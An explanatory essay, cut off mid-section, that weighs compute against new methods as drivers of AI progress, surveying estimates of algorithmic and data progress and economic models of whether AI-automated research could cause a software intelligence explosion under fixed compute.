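# Compute or ideas: what drives AI progress

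## What do the two views claim, and how can compute and ideas be compared?

Artificial intelligence has improved both because developers have used far more computing power and because researchers have found better ways to use it. Forecasters disagree about which matters more. The compute-centric view is that growth in computing power is the main driver of progress and sets its pace, and that new methods follow from it. The idea-centric view is that new methods are the main driver, or at least the scarce input, so more computing power alone brings limited gains. Forecasters will predict different things for the next decade depending on whether they expect the supply of chips or a few good insights to set the pace.

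Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make it. Labs also use experiment compute for trial runs that test whether new ideas work. Serving users, which engineers call inference, takes another large share. Dwarkesh Patel, in the November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference.

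### Effective compute

Ideas have no natural unit, so researchers measure a better method by how much computation it saves. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the reasoning in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). On a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side, models built with the same methods form a rising line. A better method, such as a new way of filtering the training data, shifts the line to the left, because developers can reach each level of capability with less computation. The size of the shift is the method's compute multiplier. Effective compute is a training run's actual FLOP times the accumulated multipliers of the methods behind it.

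Suppose a lab trained last year's model with 10^24 FLOP and trains this year's with 10^25, ten times as much. Suppose also that over the year researchers found methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. The new run then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, meaning that a lab using the old methods would need that much compute, 30 times last year's, to do as well. Because the two gains multiply, the fair way to compare them is in doublings. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings and a threefold increase about 1.6, so in this example the extra FLOP supplied roughly two thirds of the growth in effective compute and the better methods one third.

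Software progress is the decline over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Many researchers call it algorithmic progress, which Ho thinks is probably a misnomer because it includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and better data may account for most of it.

The arithmetic works only if the old and new lines on the graph are parallel, meaning that a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Some methods save more in larger runs, so no single multiplier describes them. Effective compute also measures every idea by how much computation it saves. A method that achieved something the old methods could not achieve at any scale would have no finite multiplier. People who say that AI needs a new paradigm often have such a method in mind, so adding up past savings cannot settle their claim.

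### Three claims under one name

"Compute or ideas?" covers three disputes. The first is over which of the two explains the gains so far. The second is over whether labs today are short of compute for experiments or of ideas worth testing. The third is over whether present systems will keep improving as developers scale them up or will need to be replaced. These systems are large neural networks that learn first from an enormous body of human writing and then by trial and error on scored tasks.

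A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Someone can credit scale with most of the past decade's gains and also think it has now done most of what it can. Someone else might think that no new methods are needed but that labs waste their chips on mediocre experiments. Richard Sutton, the field's best-known advocate of computation, still expects other systems to supersede today's language models.

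### The bitter lesson and a reply

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling price of computing. The available computation hardly changes during a single research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in human expertise.

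His examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search at scale succeeded in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and "generalized cylinders", but modern neural networks use almost none of these built-in concepts and work much better.

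These cases are striking, but Sutton picked them and doesn't count the cases where built-in knowledge kept its lead. They are also weaker evidence against ideas than readers often suppose, because search and learning are themselves ideas, and somebody had to work out how a program could learn Go from its own games. Sutton offers a rule for choosing among ideas. He stated it directly in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, when he asked for "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation".

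The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's 2019 essay within days, in *A Better Lesson*. His main complaint was that human ingenuity had moved to parts of the work that Sutton didn't count. The networks that made image recognition work are convolutional, meaning their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Making a network learn this would make training many times more expensive. Engineers also choose the architecture and the training regime, and people assemble and label the data. Where designers leave something out, the systems can fail in ways no person would. In Brooks's example, a network mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a human driver knows that stop signs are red. He wrote that it was "sleight of hand" to describe all this as success without human knowledge.

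Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. He pointed out that Moore's law was slowing and that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, while a brain needs 20 watts.

Sutton cites the convolutional network to show how little designers need to build in, while Brooks cites it to show that they still build in something. They agree on the facts about the network but disagree about how much credit its designers deserve. As Brooks feared, training became too expensive for most universities, but companies paid for it and the systems kept improving. His point about relocated labour has held up better. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

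### The case for a new paradigm

Ilya Sutskever is an unlikely spokesman for the idea-centric view because he helped to start the era of scale. He co-wrote AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed what graphics processors (GPUs) could do for deep learning, and co-founded OpenAI. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In the November 2025 interview, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

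Sutskever's account of the scaling years favors the compute view. Developers had found a recipe that reliably produced better models from more data and computation, and companies loved it because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of human text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what the systems can do. He also says the industry was left with "more companies than ideas" because everyone had copied the same recipe.

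Sutskever thinks today's models lack the ability to generalise. He compares them to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He also cites Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, who observed that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain part of that, since our ancestors needed good vision and balance, but it can hardly explain why people learn mathematics and programming so efficiently. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

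Sutskever argued from past experiments that researchers now have enough compute to make discoveries. In the 1990s, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to prove them. AlexNet later needed only two GPUs, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64, which he guessed might equal two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer won people over because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and asked how a lab with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without a great deal of compute. Sutskever agreed about the history but replied that SSI, which had then raised $3 billion, needed only enough compute to convince itself and others, and that larger rivals used much of theirs for inference and many separate projects. He still thinks that more compute helps in building the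 best possible system.

Some readers took Sutskever to mean that scaling was finished. *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that he corrected this within days, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

Sutton doubts language models for a different reason. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Patel, he said that they learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent system should act, see what happens and adjust. He argued that they have no goal in the world, and so no way to tell whether an answer was right. He called it an interesting question whether they are an instance of his own bitter lesson, since they use enormous computation but also draw on human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance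 of the lesson. Patel asked why such a system could not start from a language model. Sutton conceded that in principle it could, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

By 2026 Sutton had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents of this kind. He told Sequoia Capital that language models were both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, and he called the industry's use of synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed explained that an expert has to decide which synthetic data are worth generating, so human labour is still the bottleneck. Brooks had made a similar complaint, but he concluded that we should recognise that labour, while Javed and Sutton want to eliminate it.

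Nobody has said exactly what a new paradigm is, which makes the discussion harder. Since 2024, for example, labs have put more and more computation into reinforcement learning, which produced "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Ho counts this as software progress. Sutskever described it to Patel as a move from one type of scaling to another, then wondered whether "scaling" was the right word.

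If the case for a new paradigm is read as a forecast that present methods would soon level off, the evidence from 2026 counts against it. Models of the existing kind kept setting records. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its general index of capabilities and reached a new high on the mathematical version. Patel, who had been among the most persistent in arguing that AI still needed continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, also shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote in November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expected it by 2030. AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked had persuaded him that it would make similar progress in AI research.

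Success in mathematics is weaker evidence against Sutton than it looks, because he had already set mathematics apart in 2025. He argued that finding a proof is a clear goal and resembles ordinary planning, while knowledge of the physical world has to come from contact with it. Success in mathematics also doesn't refute Sutskever's milder claim that something is missing, but it makes that claim matter less for forecasts. A missing idea holds progress back only until someone finds it, and if Patel is right about AI research, present systems may find it.

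### Why the inputs are entangled

SSI itself shows how hard it is to have ideas without compute. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in the company and supply it with its newest systems, which would raise SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quoted Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," and noted that SSI had not yet released any notable models or papers. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be near. Scaling up after doing the research fits Sutskever's earlier statement that small experiments are enough for discovery, but it also means that the most prominent bet on ideas now includes a very large order of chips.

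Compute enables the experiments that lead to new ideas, and new ideas also affect how much compute labs need. Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention with V3, a model that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B, or better, on roughly a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. Many commentators concluded that labs would now need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued the opposite in an essay published in the following weeks, and gave two reasons.

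The first is a performance effect. A method that gets more out of each FLOP increases what labs gain from the largest training runs, so they have more reason to do them. This holds only for methods that still work at the largest scale, as the essay expected DeepSeek's to do. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, mostly helps other developers catch up. There is also a substitution effect. When AI becomes cheaper, firms use it for work they would otherwise pay people to do, so total spending on AI can rise even as the price of each task falls.

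Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made a similar point with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI gave the analogy little weight because most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces consumption. It pointed instead to spending on AI compute, which had grown more than a thousandfold while training became several times more efficient each year. This shows that efficiency doesn't always cut spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors had other reasons to be enthusiastic.

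Ordinary computing shows how the argument could fail. Between 1945 and 2006 the real cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. For decades buyers responded by spending more, until spending on computing equipment reached about 1% of American GDP in 2000. Then the share declined, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. If AI stopped improving at roughly the level of a chatbot, the same thing would happen, and a better algorithm would just reduce spending on computation. But if AI can replace workers generally, the market is far larger. Wages and other labour income make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware when Epoch AI made the comparison. Whether better ideas raise or lower the demand for chips therefore depends on how much more AI can improve.

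## How much past progress came from better methods, and did those methods need scale?

The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a collection that researchers have long used to compare models. Each model's score is its loss, which is lower when its predictions are better.

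Researchers already knew that loss falls in a regular way as models get bigger and train on more text. Ho and colleagues started from this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Ho and colleagues added time to the equation by making the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage every year, so a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. They estimated the two growth rates by fitting the equation to the 231 models. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so the two rates together give the growth in effective compute from better methods.

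The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that accurately predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. It implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year. By comparison, under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

This figure is more uncertain than many people who quote it realise. Epoch AI's blog post and the preprint both gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is far wider despite the lower confidence level. That range corresponds to an improvement of between about 1.5 and 64 times a year.

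Compute still contributed more than methods. In the blog post, the researchers used Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing credit among causes that act together. More compute and training data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and new algorithms for 5–40%. The transformer alone was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

The study covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later phase that produces reasoning models, and its data stop in 2023, so it serves best as a historical baseline.

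### Faster estimates since 2024

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A typical benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the method combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it.

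To separate software from compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four models of different sizes built with the same recipe, so the differences within a generation show how much capability extra compute adds. They subtracted that from the improvement at the frontier and credited the rest, about 6 times a year, to software. This is weak evidence about the whole industry because it comes from twelve models made by one company. The estimate also depends heavily on which generation is used. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20.

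In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher instead asked how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a composite index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with the least training compute so far. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and a weighted average of the lines gave a fall of about 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The lines for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, so the method is sensitive to a few unusual models.

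Catching up can be faster than moving the frontier because developers can use the leading model to help train their own. Developers who do this through distillation usually count only the small model's compute. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the second model, but someone had to train the larger one first. Scher's figures also leave out the compute that reasoning models use when they answer, and a commenter pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind.

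*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar split between frontier models and followers among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute had grown roughly 5,000-fold and explained 80–90% of performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods mattered much more away from the frontier, where the least compute that any major developer needed for a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

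Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than the 2024 figure partly because Ho tried to count post-training. Labs publish very little about how much compute post-training uses, so the estimate is a judgement, and Ho said it might change from one day to the next.

All the statistical estimates have a further problem. The 2024 model assumes that every lab has equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. If the labs with the biggest training runs also have the best methods, the model will count some of the gains from methods as gains from compute, and its estimate of software progress will be too low. If labs that are short of chips work hardest on efficiency, the estimate will be too high. Ho conceded that true growth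 might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated, and called the objection potentially devastating.

The premise of Whitfill's objection looks right. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and that models from the same developer could differ 40-fold in efficiency. After allowing for fixed differences between developers, they still found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or three to four times a year, which is close to the old baseline. This doesn't fully answer Whitfill, because a developer's advantage can change over time, but it makes a rate near zero hard to believe.

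These figures differ from the rate at which AI gets cheaper to use. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model, which falls when software improves, but also when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that such prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After they adjusted for competition and cheaper hardware, the remaining decline was about 3-fold a year.

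### A few large changes and many small ones

At the rate in the 2024 study, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments in which they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how this affected the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed it by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for methods they hadn't tested still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

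Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes. The LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, which takes a transformer about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes a few times 10^16 FLOP. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute, so its advantage more than doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. When they compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the main improvements since 2017, loss fell almost equally steeply in both.

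They identified one other innovation whose value grows with scale, a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. A group led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI published an earlier rule in 2020. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that this rule gave too little to text. The two rules give similar results in small runs but diverge in large ones.

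Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level they took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the first two changes, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

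This changes what the earlier estimates mean. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines a world in which everyone adopts the transformer in 2018 and then only scales it up. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs would keep growing, and Epoch AI's method would record that growth as continuing algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a calculation. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern design improves in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not improve when compared with a slightly older transformer. The 2024 study did test equations in which the slope could change. They performed almost as well as the preferred one, so the historical data could not show whether the slope had changed.

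The reconstruction's totals for 2023 rest on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. Making the gap between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curve tied to the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. I would therefore trust the finding that a few scale-dependent changes dominate more than the total of 3,360, even though that total is within a factor of seven of Epoch AI's.

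*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago study that reached a similar conclusion to Gundlach and colleagues. The team sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which help only in large models. Three compute-independent improvements together cut the compute needed for a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 3.5. The team classed the transformer as compute-dependent and took a figure for its compute savings, 10 to 50 times, from the literature. Because the team ran its experiments at one size, it based the classification mostly on reading about which methods were still used in large models. The study therefore adds little independent evidence about how savings change with scale.

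The share that needed scale could be even higher. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each word, and Gundlach and colleagues gave this design a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10^20.

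### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and measured loss on more of that text, so their experiments could not detect any gain from choosing better text. They also did not cover post-training. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the improvement came from better data.

Developers once trained models on raw web pages, but they now filter and rewrite the text and add synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge points to Microsoft's small Phi models, which performed unusually well after training on synthetic data, and to the money that labs pay specialist data companies. He accepts that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning. Ho finds Millidge's argument persuasive but incomplete, because some studies tried to exclude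 distilled models and still found rapid progress. Unlike scale-dependence, the argument explains why models improved so much in 2025, when training compute hardly grew.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss. With 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest recipe and data improved compute efficiency over the oldest pair by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in all, well below the 44-fold gain you get by multiplying the two separate gains.

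This is the best evidence for Millidge's view, but it comes from very small models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters most when a model has little capacity to waste, and that large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study that supports this, in which filtering helped at low compute but not filtering was best with enough compute. Patel and Han also think that their measure undervalues work on model design. Much of that work stopped large training runs from failing or running out of memory, which made more compute usable but didn't save any in a small run.

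The two sets of experiments are compatible. Most of the gain comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction when the models grow and the data stay the same, but from the data when the data change and the models stay small. Nobody has published an experiment that varies both at the scale of a frontier model, so we don't know how much each source contributes at that scale.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

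Hobbyists and researchers have kept trying to match GPT-2 for less money, and their results offer a check on all this. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported the latest result (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips for about $43,000. Karpathy beat its score in 3.04 hours on eight NVIDIA H100s for about $73.

That is a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5 times a year, including gains from better hardware. Training time fell only 55-fold, and that comparison also uses different chips. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 in the cost reduction to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to code that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware, the reduction is about 100-fold, or slightly less than 2 times a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model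 and presents these numbers as a plausibility check.

They fit into his wider account, which sorts improvements into five categories. The first is core algorithms, which in his view have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The second is changes that let models handle longer documents, whose value he can't quantify. The third is code optimisation, which has a ceiling because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. The fourth is data. The fifth is changes such as reasoning and learning from human feedback, which gave models new abilities and are poorly described by a compute multiplier.

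In one public contest, entrants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, all using the same data and eight H100s, so better hardware can't explain the gains. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. That 31-fold speedup works out to more than 6 times a year if all the ideas were new. Gundlach argues in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) that the starting point resembled GPT-2 itself, so the speedup includes improvements from the whole period since 2019. On that assumption, the rate is 1.61 times a year. Almost all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP, and very little from running the chips more efficiently.

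Adding a rough allowance for better data raises Gundlach's figure to about 2.2 times a year. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has acknowledged that some of its tricks suit only tiny models, so part of the gain would disappear in a larger run. Even so, someone who had never trained anything bigger than GPT-2 would have seen the compute required fall by roughly half every year. But many of those savings came from researchers whose own supply of compute was growing quickly, and we can't tell from the GPT-2 record how many they would have found without that growth.

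## If ideas get harder to find, could AI researchers speed up progress without more compute?

The number of researchers was growing quickly too, and steady progress may depend on that growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. In its best-known example, Moore's law, chip density kept doubling, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In almost every case the paper examines, research became less productive, and growth continued because people put much more effort into it.

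If AI systems could do the research, labs could expand their research workforce without hiring anyone. A software improvement would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. Forecasters call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it makes progress faster and faster while hardware stays roughly fixed. That could happen only if the AI workforce grew fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

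### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

A is the quality of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps at any one time. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is below 1, a workforce of constant size takes longer to achieve each doubling of A than the one before.

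When labour grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/(1−φ) times that rate. This ratio, r, is the returns to software research, or the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose AI supplies the labour. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so we can replace L with A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is greater than 1 (equivalent to r > 1 when φ is below 1), each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

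Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Mathematically, infinitely many such doublings would fit into eight months, but in reality physical limits would stop the process at some point.

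Software could still improve dramatically even if progress were slowing down. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

Moore's law shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly 20 times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers, which means r was about 5. Unlike gains in chip density, gains in AI software might themselves supply more researchers.

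Substituting A for L works only for some kinds of software progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers a lab can run. Better capabilities raise the limit on what those researchers can achieve, but growth can't stay exponential if their number stays fixed.

### Estimates of r

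The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used more careful statistical methods on several kinds of software. Their central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. They got 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The computer vision estimate uses the number of researchers as the input, so it doesn't account for how good they were or how much computing power they had.

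Eth and Davidson thought the true figure for AI was probably higher, about 1 to 4, because the estimates leave out new capabilities, post-training, and methods that make a finished model run faster. The last two multiply the gains from better training. They then lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2 because all the historical data come from a time when researchers had more computing power every year. Both ranges include the threshold of 1, so most of the argument is about how much to lower the estimate for this growth in computing power.

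### Can labour replace experiments?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and on fixed hardware, adding researchers doesn't add chips for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about each experiment. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress.

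*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how this changes the condition for an explosion. When σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1, but when σ is below 1, an explosion also requires φ to be above 1, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

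Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one lab in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They found that labs responded by buying far more compute per employee, which suggests that labs could easily use one in place of the other. They estimated σ at 2.58.

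They then tried a version in which progress depends on the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. Each FLOP got cheaper, but models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. They estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up progress.

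I wouldn't put much weight on either estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption, which holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which would make compute and researchers weak complements rather than substitutes.

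If labour and compute are even weak complements in AI research, fixed compute limits how fast progress can go. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the two equal weight and sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, at about 0.83. With compute fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then make software progress at most about 30 times faster than today. With σ at 0.7, a published estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times.

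Davidson doubts that economic estimates from factories apply well to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well. He thinks the true σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion. However, his own formula suggests that limited compute would slow progress somewhat fairly early. A thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 32 times faster if σ is 1, but only about 10 times faster if σ is 0.83.

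Davidson's more important reply is that better software lets researchers run each experiment with less compute. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the frontier moves up too, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is good evidence that σ isn't zero, though some of the measured improvement came from using older methods at larger scale.

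Labs can also learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a familiar training recipe will scale is easier than telling which new recipe will scale well. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

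### Choosing better experiments

A lab with a fixed number of chips would also gain from choosing its experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how good AI models are at this. They gave each model eight research problems in areas such as fine-tuning and selecting training data. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

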